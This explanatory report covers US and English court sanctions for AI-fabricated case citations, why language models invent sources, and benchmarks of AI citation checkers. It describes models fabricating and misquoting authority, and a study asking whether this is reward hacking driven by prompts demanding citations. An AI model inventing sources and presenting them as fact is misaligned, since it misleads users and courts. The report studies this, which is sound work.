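# Court sanctions for AI-fabricated citations and what they show about accountability for AI output

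## How invented citations reach a court, and the duties that already applied

Since 2023, lawyers and people representing themselves have filed court papers that cite judicial decisions no court ever issued. The text usually comes from a large language model such as ChatGPT, and the filer usually did not look up the cited decisions before filing. Judges have responded with sanctions, including fines, orders to pay the opponent's legal fees, removal of a lawyer from the case, and sometimes dismissal of the claim. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), using lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin's database, counts 1,058 such cases in the United States by the start of June 2026, about 60% of them involving people without a lawyer.

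### Mata v. Avianca

The problem became widely known through an ordinary injury claim. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in February 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his left knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca moved the case to federal court and in January 2023 asked for dismissal, arguing that Mata had missed the two-year time limit in the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs injuries on international flights. Mata's side needed to show that something had paused the time limit, which lawyers call tolling, and proposed the airline's bankruptcy.

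Steven Schwartz, of the firm Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, did the research. He had practised only in state courts, and the firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from press reports and family and assumed it worked like a search engine. He first asked it to argue that bankruptcy tolls the time limit, and it did so without citing any case. He then typed requests such as "show me more cases", and ChatGPT generated names, citations and excerpts. Judge Castel issued the sanctions opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* on 22 June 2023. In all the research prompts that appear in it, Schwartz asked for support for a conclusion and never asked whether the conclusion was right.

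Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing of 1 March 2023 under penalty of perjury. LoDuca read it for flow and grammar but did not look up any of the cases.

Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the decisions, and listed seven by name. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it but did not tell LoDuca what was in it. In April the judge, whose own search had also failed, ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca got an extra week by falsely claiming to be on vacation (Schwartz was the one away), and on 25 April filed an affidavit that Schwartz had written. It attached excerpts of the invented decisions, with a note that they might be incomplete, and did not mention ChatGPT. The lawyers did not admit where the cases came from until 25 May, after the judge had issued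 an order to show cause, which requires the recipient to explain why the court should not impose sanctions.

Six of the decisions did not exist. The best known, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, carried the names of three real appeal judges and a docket number from another case. It begins as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then becomes a claim by Anish Varghese, whom an airline had turned away from an overbooked flight out of Bangkok. Castel called the decision's legal analysis "gibberish" and thought the opening passages alone would have shown it was fake.

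The judge held the two lawyers and their firm jointly liable for a $5,000 penalty and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge named as an author in the fake opinions. Avianca had not asked for its legal fees, and the judge did not award them.

The $5,000 fine was for how the lawyers acted after their citations were challenged, not for using ChatGPT. The opinion's second sentence finds "nothing inherently improper about using a reliable artificial intelligence tool for assistance", and Castel wrote that the record would look quite different if the lawyers had admitted the truth soon after Avianca's reply or the April orders. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, also place the offence after the challenge. They identify it as conscious avoidance, the legal term for deliberately not confirming something one knows is very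 probably true. Schwartz had searched for *Varghese*, failed to find it and kept quiet.

That reading fits Schwartz well but is slightly too lenient on LoDuca. Castel found that LoDuca had acted in bad faith on 1 March, before anyone had complained, by signing the filing without any inquiry. The opinion also emphasizes bad faith for a procedural reason. In the federal courts of New York, a judge who raises sanctions without a request must find that the lawyer subjectively acted in bad faith. If the opponent asks for sanctions instead, the lawyer gets 21 days to withdraw the paper, and after that unreasonable conduct is enough. Avianca never asked for sanctions, but if it had, the court could have sanctioned the same filing under that lower standard.

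### What a citation is for

In the United States, England and other common-law countries, decisions of higher courts bind the courts below them, so much of the law exists only in past judgments. A lawyer who argues that bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing has to cite a decision in which a court held that, and the citation gives its location. The citation for *Varghese*, "925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)", refers to page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, third series, which prints the decisions of the federal appeals courts. The brackets give the court (the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, in the south-eastern United States) and the year. Anyone can look up a citation, often on a free website. Page 1339 of that volume is part of *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of a different court that starts on page 1291.

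Judges can run such look-ups too, but the system works on the assumption that they mostly won't need to. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, Sharp (2025) adopted a passage on this point for the English High Court: the administration of justice depends on judges being able "to rely without question on the integrity of those who appear before" them. When that trust fails, the opponent pays lawyers to search for cases that don't exist, and the client of the lawyer who cited them may lose arguments that real precedents would have supported.

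False precedents can also spread. Castel appended the fake *Varghese* to the sanctions opinion as a warning, with a watermark telling readers not to cite it. UNC Law Library recounts that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal research databases, where a careful lawyer would check a citation, at first loaded its full text and added links to the citations inside it. Within a few days both had replaced the text with an image.

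The text of *Varghese* contains two kinds of error that need different checks. Some of the decisions it cites do not exist. A reference to a nonexistent case, statute or quotation is a fabricated citation. Other decisions exist at the citation given but have nothing to do with the point, which makes them misrepresented authority. For instance, *Begier v. IRS* is a real 1990 Supreme Court decision, but it does not discuss the bankruptcy stay, the automatic halt to claims on which the whole argument rested. Looking up a citation exposes a fabricated case, but somebody has to read the decision to detect misrepresented authority or a false quotation from a real case. Elrod (2026), writing in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* for the federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reported that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements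 of law attributed to real cases. If so, checking takes longer than it did in 2023.

### Why a language model can cite a case that does not exist

Hallucination is language model output that is false or has no source but is stated as fact. It is better explained as the model doing what its training optimised it to do than as the malfunction the word suggests.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns from an enormous body of text which strings of words are probable. Legal citations recur constantly in that text, so the model learns their format very well, but it learns less reliably which volume and page belong to which parties. Some of the errors in *Varghese* seem to result from this. The real Supreme Court case *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* is at 516 U.S. 217, but the fake text cites a case of that name at 516 F.3d 1237. The real *In re BDC 56 LLC* is at 330 F.3d 111, but the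 fake one is at 330 B.R. 466. Both fake citations have the right name and volume number but the wrong series of reports.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put the general point into mathematics. Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Now build a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are random errors, and use the model to sort them, counting a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Write err_iiv for the share it sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and err for the rate at which the model generates errors when it produces text itself. Then

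err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures how far the model's probabilities are off at that threshold, a quantity that ordinary pretraining keeps small. The ratio |V|/|E| is small too when there are many ways to be wrong, as with a birthday, which has 364 false dates for each true one. So a model that cannot tell true statements from false ones will generate false ones, at a rate of roughly twice its sorting error or more. This holds even if every sentence in the training data is true.

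For facts that follow no pattern, the bound is simpler. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues use birthdays and dissertation titles as their examples and do not discuss law reports, but the page number of an obscure ruling seems to be the same sort of fact, since no one can work it out from the parties' names. Models seldom get facts wrong when they appear many times in the training text, as famous cases do, but a lawyer with a hard point to argue usually wants a more obscure case.

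Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors, but most of the standard tests for comparing models reward guessing. They award one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore gains a tenth of a point on average by answering and nothing by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose telling the model to answer only above a stated confidence t, and deducting t/(1−t) points for a mistake. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right. Courts arguably judge filings more like this, since nine sound citations do not make up for an invented one.

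Letting the model search a database helps, but when the search doesn't produce a confident answer, the usual scoring still favours a guess. Hallucination is not inevitable, though. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a fixed list of questions and otherwise replied "I don't know". Such a program would be a poor research tool. Elrod, citing an OpenAI article with the same title as their paper, wrote that the problem has "no end in sight". That is more pessimistic than the research, which ends with a proposed remedy.

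The wording of a request also affects how often models fabricate or misrepresent sources. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions, a third of them on US federal case law, to twelve versions of openly downloadable models, some fresh from pretraining and some with further training. In the further-trained models, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated or misrepresented source rose from 34% under a neutral prompt to 74% when the prompt asked for at least two citations. In the models fresh from pretraining, the share fell from 9% to under 1%, though those models rarely cited anything. The request for citations might have led to more false sources simply by making answers longer, so Naboulsi also asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. Under that prompt, the share in the further-trained models was about 28 percentage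 points lower than with the request for citations.

These rates should not be expected in everyday use, because a third of the questions had no correct citation by design and the models, at 8 to 70 billion parameters, were much less capable than frontier models. The experiment also doesn't show whether training had rewarded fabrication or the models were merely following instructions. Still, Schwartz typed "show me more cases" about a proposition with little or no real case law behind it, which looks close to the worst thing he could have asked.

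### The duties that already applied

Existing rules already covered fabricated citations. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in the federal trial courts, anyone who presents a paper to the court certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal contentions are supported by existing law or by a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law. Castel reasoned that a fake opinion is neither existing law nor an argument for changing it. The certification also covers "later advocating" a paper, so a lawyer who learns that a citation is false and leaves it standing violates the rule even if the original filing was innocent. People without lawyers make the same certification. Firms share responsibility for their lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional, and a sanction may go no further than deterrence requires.

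A court also has inherent power to punish abuse of its process, whether or not a written rule covers the conduct. Castel relied on this power as an alternative ground, while noting the Supreme Court's instruction in *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991) to use it with restraint. The power is useful on appeal, where Rule 11 does not apply. Elrod cited it there alongside an appellate rule that allows discipline for "conduct unbecoming a member of the bar", and explained that the court had considered a special rule on AI and judged the existing rules sufficient.

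Lawyers also owe duties under their licences, and the state authorities that grant those licences can discipline them separately from any action by a judge. Most states base these duties on the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organisation. Restrepo and colleagues review the rules that bear on invented cases. Rule 1.1 requires competence, which an official comment extends to the benefits and risks of relevant technology, and Rule 1.3 requires diligence. Rule 3.3, on candour, forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to a court. Rules 5.1 and 5.3 make senior lawyers responsible for supervising colleagues and assistants. On their account, filing an unchecked citation is at first a failure of competence and diligence. It becomes a breach of candour if the lawyer continues to rely on the case after learning, or having strong notice,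 that it is fake. Schwartz and LoDuca more or less moved from the first kind of breach to the second between March and April 2023.

In July 2024 the ABA applied these rules to generative AI in its Formal Opinion 512. Under the opinion, lawyers must understand what such tools can and cannot do before using them in a client's work. It also covers confidentiality, communication with clients, supervision and billing. The opinion created no new offence, but together with similar guidance from several states it weakened the defence Schwartz had offered, that he did not know the program could make up a case. In February 2026 Elrod wrote that if ignorance had ever been an excuse, it "is certainly no longer so".

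English law imposes much the same duties. Sharp held that lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on a colleague's AI research, must check it against authoritative sources such as the National Archives' database of judgments. She also held that the court has an inherent power to enforce this, with responses ranging from public criticism to referral to the police.

### A natural experiment, of a rough kind

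Many courts have thus faced nearly the same error, under old and broadly similar duties, but have responded differently. That gives the record some of the features of a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than a researcher expose similar groups to different treatments, allowing their outcomes to be compared. The comparison is rough because judges fit the penalty to the conduct, so lawyers who received heavier sanctions had often behaved worse to begin with. The record also contains only the instances in which, as UNC Law Library observes, somebody got caught and the court reported it.

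The responses differ partly in whom they hold responsible. This can be the user who requested and filed the text, the vendor that makes or sells the tool, or the institution where the user works, such as a law firm, a prosecutor's office or a court. In *Mata*, the court held the two users and their firm responsible. Schwartz had looked elsewhere for cases because the firm's research subscription was limited. The order required nothing of OpenAI, the vendor, which was not a party to the case.

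## Finding a false citation and establishing where it came from

Somebody has to notice a false citation before a court can hold anyone responsible for it. In *Mata*, Avianca's lawyers did so within two weeks. Many of the errors courts see now are harder to spot, because the cited case exists and only the filer's account of it is false.

### Five kinds of error

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) draws on real court filings to sort false citations into five types. A single citation can belong to more than one type.

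- A non-existent citation leads to no case at all. A plaintiff without a lawyer in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", and there is no such decision.
- In a case name mismatch, the name and the reference belong to different cases. A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*.
- An incorrect pincite gives the wrong page within the right case, for example page 511 for a passage on page 514.
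- A verbatim misquote puts words in quotation marks that the decision does not contain. A plaintiff in Colorado attributed to *Chambers v. NASCO*, the Supreme Court decision on inherent power, a line about sanctioning bad-faith conduct that is not in it.
- Content misrepresentation is the use of a real case for something it does not say. A defence lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for the rule that a plaintiff must identify the exact defamatory words and their origin, which that decision does not discuss.

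Looking up a citation exposes non-existent cases and mismatched names, but someone has to read the decision to find the other errors. Wrong page numbers do less harm but are hard to check, because commercial publishers set the page breaks and free copies of decisions sometimes leave them out.

Elrod's remark in *Fletcher* that false statements about real cases are now common fits other recent rulings. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), the California Court of Appeal found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in an opening brief were false, although most of the cases were real. In *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal decided in March 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court listed 20 problem authorities from one brief. Four were invented cases. The judges treated the other sixteen as real, but found invented quotations attached to twelve of them. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, reports figures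 from a public tracker of court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of its 2,203 matters (42%), somebody had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. These figures come from a single point in time, so they can't confirm a trend.

Better tools probably explain part of the shift. A program that searches a database before it writes will usually name a case that exists, but it can still misdescribe it. Demir cites a test in which commercial legal research tools of this kind hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Ordinary chatbots have also improved, at least at naming cases that exist. Liu and colleagues found invented or mismatched cases in 6.57% of GPT-5.1's citations, against about 25% for early ChatGPT models. More lawyers may also now confirm that each case exists before filing, without checking what it says, which would remove the invented cases but leave other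 errors.

### How well software finds them

Reading every cited decision is slow, so an obvious alternative is to have AI do it. Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite to test this, using 1,300 short texts. A thousand are excerpts from briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so that the originals would be free of AI errors. The researchers planted errors in half of these excerpts. They changed a volume, series or page to something implausible, swapped in another case's name, altered a page number, replaced one or two words of a quotation with synonyms, or rewrote a holding so that it was wrong. When they changed a case's name or reference, they changed it throughout the brief so that a model could not catch the error by comparing two mentions. The other 300 texts are statements of holdings that language models had written for an earlier study. The researchers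 checked these by hand and found 42 correct.

They then ran five models on 390 of the texts, once from memory and once as agents. An agent could take up to 30 steps, searching the web and CourtListener, a free database of American court decisions, while keeping a running record of what it had confirmed. The best of the five, OpenAI's GPT-5, found 58.2% of the errors from memory and 84.4% as an agent. That share is its recall. Precision is the share of a model's warnings that are right, and the F1 score combines the two:

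F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-5's F1 as an agent was 55.0%. Liu and colleagues report that its precision was 40.8%, using flagged passages as the unit for both measures. This means about six in ten of its warnings were false.

Precision would be lower in an ordinary brief. In the benchmark, 1,107 of 4,499 citations (24.6%) were false, and one would hope that most lawyers do better than that. In 1,000 citations with the benchmark's mix, GPT-5 catches about 208 of the 246 false ones. Its precision of 40.8% means that it also raises about 301 false alarms on the 754 sound ones, or 0.40 per sound citation. If recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same while false citations become rarer, precision falls quickly. The table gives the same calculation for Anthropic's agent Claude Code running Opus 4.8, a newer system that Liu and colleagues added. It had a recall of 62.8%,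 a precision of 76.1% and the highest F1, 68.8%.

| Share of citations that are false | Precision, GPT-5 agent | Precision, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 24.6% (benchmark) | 41% | 76% |
| 10% | 19% | 52% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% |
| 1% | 2% | 9% |

In a brief with 100 citations, five of them false, GPT-5 would flag about four of the false citations and 38 of the real ones. Claude Code would flag about three false citations and six real ones. These figures are rough because they assume that the 390 test texts had the same mix as the full set and that real briefs resemble them. The reliability of a warning also depends on the share of citations that are false. In a brief as bad as the one in *Noland*, nearly every warning would be right, so a tool like this is much better for checking a brief already under suspicion than for screening every incoming brief.

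Many false alarms came from gaps in CourtListener, the free database. The test contained 132 valid citations that could not be found there. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, apparently because it treated a case's absence from the database as proof that the case was invented. GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and often found the case elsewhere. When the researchers examined errors that GPT-5 had missed, they found that more than a third got through because the agent used up its 30 steps, sometimes by repeating the same failed search.

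GPT-5's detection rate also varied by type of error. It caught 95.2% of altered quotations, 83.2% of misstated holdings and 52.8% of wrong page numbers. Liu and colleagues conclude that misstated holdings are the hardest to detect, but GPT-5 missed wrong page numbers more often. They are surely right that misstated holdings do the most damage. Newer models would presumably do better than GPT-5, which dates from August 2025, but no model can check a page number against a copy that has no page numbers.

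A checker must also be able to report that nothing fits, which Demir tested separately. The test uses 5,314 passages from CaseHOLD, a larger dataset drawn from American judgments. Each passage has a cited case's holding blanked out and comes with five holdings to choose from. Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case in 1,670 of them, and added a sixth option, "none", to every question. When "none" was right, six generative models still picked a holding between 37.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) and 85.6% (GPT-4o-mini) of the time. Random guessing among the six options would do so 83% of the time. Gemini had scored 88.2% with the original five options, so a model's score when the correct holding is listed is little guide to whether it will notice that the holding is missing.

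Demir ran these models at their lowest reasoning settings, and most were cheap ones, so the strongest systems might pick wrong holdings less often. The models also couldn't open the cited case and had to infer its holding from the passage around the citation, which makes the test closer to choosing an authority than to verifying one. Demir also tried "decision models", which return a probability for each option and write no text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong holding 30.1% of the time, but it also answered "none" for 26.2% of the questions that did have a correct holding. The generative models made that mistake less than 8% of the time. Jev's trade-off may well be acceptable for legal work, because a needless "none" means one extra look-up for a lawyer, while a wrong pick can end up in a brief.

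According to Mixon's *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, the lawyer in *Noland* used ChatGPT to improve his brief and then checked it with Claude, Gemini and Grok, but 21 false quotations still reached the court. Mixon, a managing attorney at the court that decided the case, concludes that AI cannot verify AI. The benchmark suggests instead that AI checking works moderately well when the model can open the sources and a person follows up on its warnings, but much less well when the model relies on memory.

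### How the judges in *Fletcher* tested the lawyer's account

Once someone has found the errors, a court usually wants to know how they got into the filing. *Fletcher v. Experian* shows how much judges can learn by asking questions.

The appeal was about a sanctions order. A trial judge had ordered the lawyer Shawn Jaffer and his firm to pay about $33,000 of their opponents' legal fees for suing without investigating the client's claims. The appeal court later set that order aside. Heather Hersh, a lawyer at the same firm, had signed a reply brief in the appeal. On 18 December 2025 the judges ordered her to show cause why they should not sanction her, and to explain whether and how she had verified what she filed. They listed 16 false quotations and five other misstatements of law or fact in the brief.

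None of the 21 was an invented case. Hersh cited *Lewis v. Brown & Root* as reversing a sanctions award, but the court had affirmed it. She quoted a concession from the brief of her opponent, the lender Bridgecrest, that Bridgecrest never wrote. She also said that nobody had served a formal Rule 11 motion, but Bridgecrest had.

Hersh answered that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases" and had believed they were accurate. The judges found this answer not credible on its face and sent her more questions, and Elrod went through her responses one at a time.

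When had she learned of the errors? From the show-cause order, Hersh said, and the judges saw no reason to doubt it.

Hersh said public versions of the cases had misled her, and she named six services as her sources. Google Scholar has no case summaries that could have contained a bad quotation. CourtListener, Justia and FindLaw do have summaries, so the judges reviewed those for the cases in the brief and found none of the false text. The other two, Casetext and vLex, are generative AI products. If the quotations came from either of them, Hersh had misled the court by describing the source as public copies of cases.

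The judges asked Hersh whether she had used AI and how she had checked the citations. She now admitted using it, but only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The judges did not believe her use was that limited. She described no steps to verify the brief's factual assertions, and they concluded that she had taken none.

The judges also asked how public copies of judgments could have produced mistakes about the record of her own case. A faulty case summary might explain a garbled precedent, but it can't explain a false quotation from Bridgecrest's brief. Hersh offered no explanation. Finally, they asked how paraphrased summaries had turned into quotations, and she repeated that she had mistaken the summaries for the courts' own words. She did not produce any of these summaries, and the judges could not find any after what Elrod described as "tremendous effort".

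The judges found that Hersh had used AI to draft much or all of the brief and had not checked it. On 18 February 2026 they ordered her to pay $2,500 to the court. Elrod wrote that the sanction would probably have been lighter if Hersh had been more forthcoming.

The opinion mentions no chat history like the one Castel could quote in *Mata*. The judges inferred that Hersh had used AI from her partial admission and from ruling out the other explanations she gave. That is fairly strong circumstantial evidence that she used it for the brief. They also thought it likely that she had used AI to write her first response to them, but Elrod gave no separate reasons for that.

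### When nobody can show that AI was involved

Other courts do not establish even that much. The filer holds the drafts and any chat history, and a false citation looks much the same whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. People also made such mistakes before chatbots existed. Liu and colleagues mention a made-up citation that a federal court in Puerto Rico discussed in 2009, and their agents found more than ten human citation errors in the old briefs that the researchers had assumed were clean.

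In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, Nebraska's highest court found two fictitious cases in a brief for a criminal appeal but did not determine where they came from (Newsroom America, *The Cat Anomaly #22*, 2026). The lawyer accepted that the cases did not exist and admitted checking too little, but could not explain how they had got into the brief. She also stated that nobody had used generative AI to write that part of it. The judges removed the citations and the arguments that rested on them, and referred the lawyer to the court's disciplinary counsel.

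They could do this because they had settled the point in *Prososki* nine months earlier. In that case, the husband's lawyer also denied using AI, and blamed a cracked laptop screen, filing the wrong draft, and careless copying from Westlaw. The judges tested these excuses much as Elrod's court had. They reasoned that careless copying might explain a few slightly wrong references, but not quotations that appear nowhere in Nebraska law. They also rejected the wrong-draft explanation, because the replacement brief the lawyer submitted the next day differed only by adding a missing section. Even so, they made no finding on AI use, and held that their analysis was "ultimately the same" with or without it. The lawyer had signed the brief and could have found the errors by searching Westlaw, or many of them by searching the state's free online library of decisions.

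In December 2025, a California appeal court ordered a lawyer to pay $7,500 over fabricated quotations and misstated cases (Bloomberg Law, *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse*, 2025). The court reasoned that whoever signs a brief is responsible for its contents, whether or not AI produced the errors.

This seems right as a rule about signatures, and it spares courts an inquiry that would often fail. The origin of an error still matters sometimes. In *Fletcher* it determined whether Hersh had told the court the truth. Anyone who wanted to blame a tool's maker would have to prove that the tool produced the text. The origin also affects the statistics. Newsroom America points out that a tracker run by Axis Intelligence listed *State v. Smith* among 48 documented AI incidents, although the tracker's rules exclude judgments that don't establish where the false citations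 came from. Any count of AI errors in court has the same difficulty, because some lawyers who used AI deny it and some false citations are human mistakes.

### Who bears the cost of checking

In *Noland*, the California Court of Appeal held that no paper filed in any court should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified". The filer is best placed to check the citations because they chose them and need to read each decision only once. If the filer doesn't, the opponent's lawyers, the judge's clerks and the judge may each have to repeat the same search. Liu and colleagues collect rulings in which courts agree that opponents and court staff are badly placed to check citations.

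The cost of checking a citation depends partly on where court decisions are kept. The American federal courts' records system charges by the page, and Liu and colleagues note that commercial databases can charge up to $100 for a search. Canada has a free public database, CanLII, with nearly complete coverage of decisions since 2001, so a tribunal there could reasonably remark that confirming a case's existence takes only a simple search. Even with free access, someone still has to spend time reading the decision.

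In *Noland*, opposing counsel either did not check the citations or did not report what they found. Sylvia Noland, a leasing agent, had sued over unpaid wages and commissions and lost, and her lawyer's appeal briefs contained the false quotations. The defendants' lawyers answered her arguments on their merits. Oncidi (2025) writes that they apparently learned of the fabrications from the court, which is why the judges ordered Noland's lawyer to pay the $10,000 sanction to the court's clerk rather than to the other side. The court also refused the defendants their legal fees. LawSites' *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) suggests that this may be the first ruling to touch on whether lawyers have a duty to detect and report an opponent's fake citations. WisBlawg (2025), the blog of the University of Wisconsin's law library, concludes that lawyers who fail to verify AI-generated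 material may now be putting fee awards at risk.

"Duty" is probably too strong a word for it. The court did not penalise the defendants' lawyers, and their clients paid for their own defence, as most American litigants do. There is a decent argument for this result. A fee award repays work that the misconduct caused, and lawyers who never noticed the false citations spent no time looking for them. The prospect of losing fees also gives opponents a reason to check. But the defendants had paid to answer a brief that the court held to be frivolous, and they bore the loss even though it was their lawyers who failed to notice the false citations.

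In *Prososki*, the wife's lawyers checked the citations in the husband's brief. Within a month of its filing, they asked the court to strike it and attached their own chart of fake and incorrect citations. The Nebraska Supreme Court struck the brief, dismissed the husband's appeal and expressly left the wife free to apply for her legal fees. A party that checks its opponent's citations may therefore recover the cost, but it has to pay first, without knowing whether there are any errors to find.

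## Deciding whether the signer is at fault and choosing the penalty

Whoever signs a filing is responsible for its citations, but a court must still decide whether the signer's conduct was bad enough to punish. American federal judges can impose sanctions on several legal grounds, each requiring its own degree of fault. Negligence means checking less than a reasonable lawyer would, and recklessness means disregarding an obvious risk. Bad faith means knowing or deliberate misconduct, which can include deliberately avoiding the truth.

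### Six routes to a sanction

| Route | Fault the court must find | What it can order |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 11, on an opponent's motion | No reasonable inquiry, and no withdrawal within 21 days | Penalties, the opponent's fees, other orders such as training |
| Rule 11, on the judge's own initiative | Courts disagree: either no reasonable inquiry, or something close to bad faith | Penalties paid to the court and other orders, but not the opponent's fees |
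| 28 U.S.C. § 1927, a statute on lawyers who drag out a case | Multiplying the proceedings "unreasonably and vexatiously"; courts differ on whether that takes bad faith | The extra costs and fees, which the lawyer pays personally |
| Appellate Rule 38 | A frivolous appeal; courts differ on whether the lawyer must have been reckless | The opponent's fees and up to double costs |
| Appellate Rule 46 | Conduct unbecoming a lawyer, or breach of a court rule | Professional discipline |
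| Inherent power | Bad faith or something equivalent | Almost anything, including fines, removal and dismissal |

Courts disagree about whether judges must find bad faith when they sanction a lawyer on their own initiative, because the lawyer then doesn't get the 21 days to withdraw the filing that an opponent's motion would allow. New York's federal courts make up for this by requiring bad faith, as Castel did in *Mata*. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a February 2026 decision from a federal trial court in New York, Failla explains that the higher standard leaves room for zealous advocacy. The federal appeals court in Boston declined to require bad faith in *Young v. City of Providence* (2005). Protecting zealous advocacy is a better reason for the higher standard when lawyers make aggressive legal arguments than when they cite invented cases, since clients don't need their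 lawyers to be free to cite nonexistent decisions.

Suppose a lawyer in New York honestly trusts a research tool, files a brief with one invented case, and withdraws it the day an opponent complains. The opponent can no longer bring a Rule 11 motion. Without finding bad faith, the judge can't impose Rule 11 sanctions on the court's own initiative or use inherent power. Section 1927 requires multiplying the proceedings, which a single, promptly withdrawn brief hardly does. In Boston, a judge could still fine the same lawyer under Rule 11 for failing to make a reasonable inquiry.

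The bad-faith requirement protects fewer lawyers than this suggests. In *Flycatcher*, Failla concluded that the lawyer, Steven Feldman, must at least have realised that his way of working with AI would very probably produce false citations. This is conscious avoidance, the same idea Castel used in *Mata*. It gets easier to prove as the risk becomes better known. Remorse doesn't rule out a finding of bad faith. Law360's *Conn. Atty To Fork Over $3,500 For AI Errors* reports that a federal judge in Connecticut found subjective bad faith in a lawyer who had expressed remorse and promised to change how he verified his work.

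### *Whiting v. City of Athens*

The heaviest appellate sanctions discussed here arose from Glenn Whiting's lawsuit against the city of Athens, Tennessee, and several of its employees over an incident at a 2022 fireworks show and what followed. He lost, and the trial judge ordered his side to pay legal fees for bringing groundless claims. Three appeals went to the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee. Van Irion represented Whiting in two of them. Russ Egli represented both Whiting and Irion in the third, which concerned sanctions.

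In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (Bush, 2026), a footnote in one of the city's briefs suggested that something was wrong with the other side's citations. The judges checked and found over two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations of fact, not counting typos, sloppy citations and anything arguable. One brief cited "Berg v. Knox County" for a rule about when judges must step aside, but the court could find no such decision, even in its own archive. The brief also cited a section of the Tennessee Code that doesn't exist and attributed three false quotations to a real Supreme Court case, *Fox v. Vice*. Perhaps worst, it complained that the trial judge had imposed sanctions without being asked and without warning, although the city had filed a motion requesting them.

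The judges ordered Irion and Egli to supply copies of every authority they had cited, highlight what they had quoted, identify who wrote the briefs, state whether they had used generative AI, and describe how they had checked the citations. The two lawyers provided none of this. They replied that the order was void because a clerk had signed it, that it was meant to harass them, and that it reflected illegal private communications within the court. They also invoked the confidentiality of lawyers' work. Bush answered that saying whether someone checked the citations does not require revealing legal advice or drafts.

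The court never learned where the citations came from. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that the court made no express finding that the lawyers had used AI. It didn't need one, because Bush adopted the rule from *Noland* that a lawyer must personally read and verify every citation, whatever its source. He added that even one fake case can justify a sanction.

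Bush then had to decide which of the available powers covered the conduct. Rule 38 covers frivolous appeals, but some of Whiting's arguments might have had support in real law. Bush therefore distinguished an appeal that is frivolous as filed, because no argument could have won it, from one that is frivolous as argued, because the arguments the lawyers made were worthless. Whiting's appeals fell into the second group because they cited invented cases. Bush read Rule 38 as requiring no intent, so even an inadvertently frivolous appeal qualifies.

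But Rule 38 allows only fees and costs, so the judges used their inherent power to impose fines as well. In the Sixth Circuit, that requires finding that the case was at least partly meritless, that the lawyer knew or should have known it, and that the lawyer had an improper purpose. Bush found an improper purpose in the lawyers' attempt to force a result the law did not allow. That seems a thin basis, because anybody who cites an invented case is in some sense trying to win with law that does not exist. The lawyers' refusal to explain themselves, which Bush also relied on, is much better evidence of improper purpose.

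The order has four main parts:

- Irion and Egli must together pay all of their opponents' reasonable legal fees in the three appeals.
- They must pay double the opponents' other costs.
- Each must pay a $15,000 fine to the court.
- The chief judge will consider whether to begin disciplinary proceedings.

The opinion sets the fine at $15,000 per lawyer for "all three appeals", or $30,000 in total, though reports differ on the amount. Dinsmore's *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals*, a law firm's summary, puts the sanctions at over $100,000. The opinion gives no such total because the court left the fees to be calculated later.

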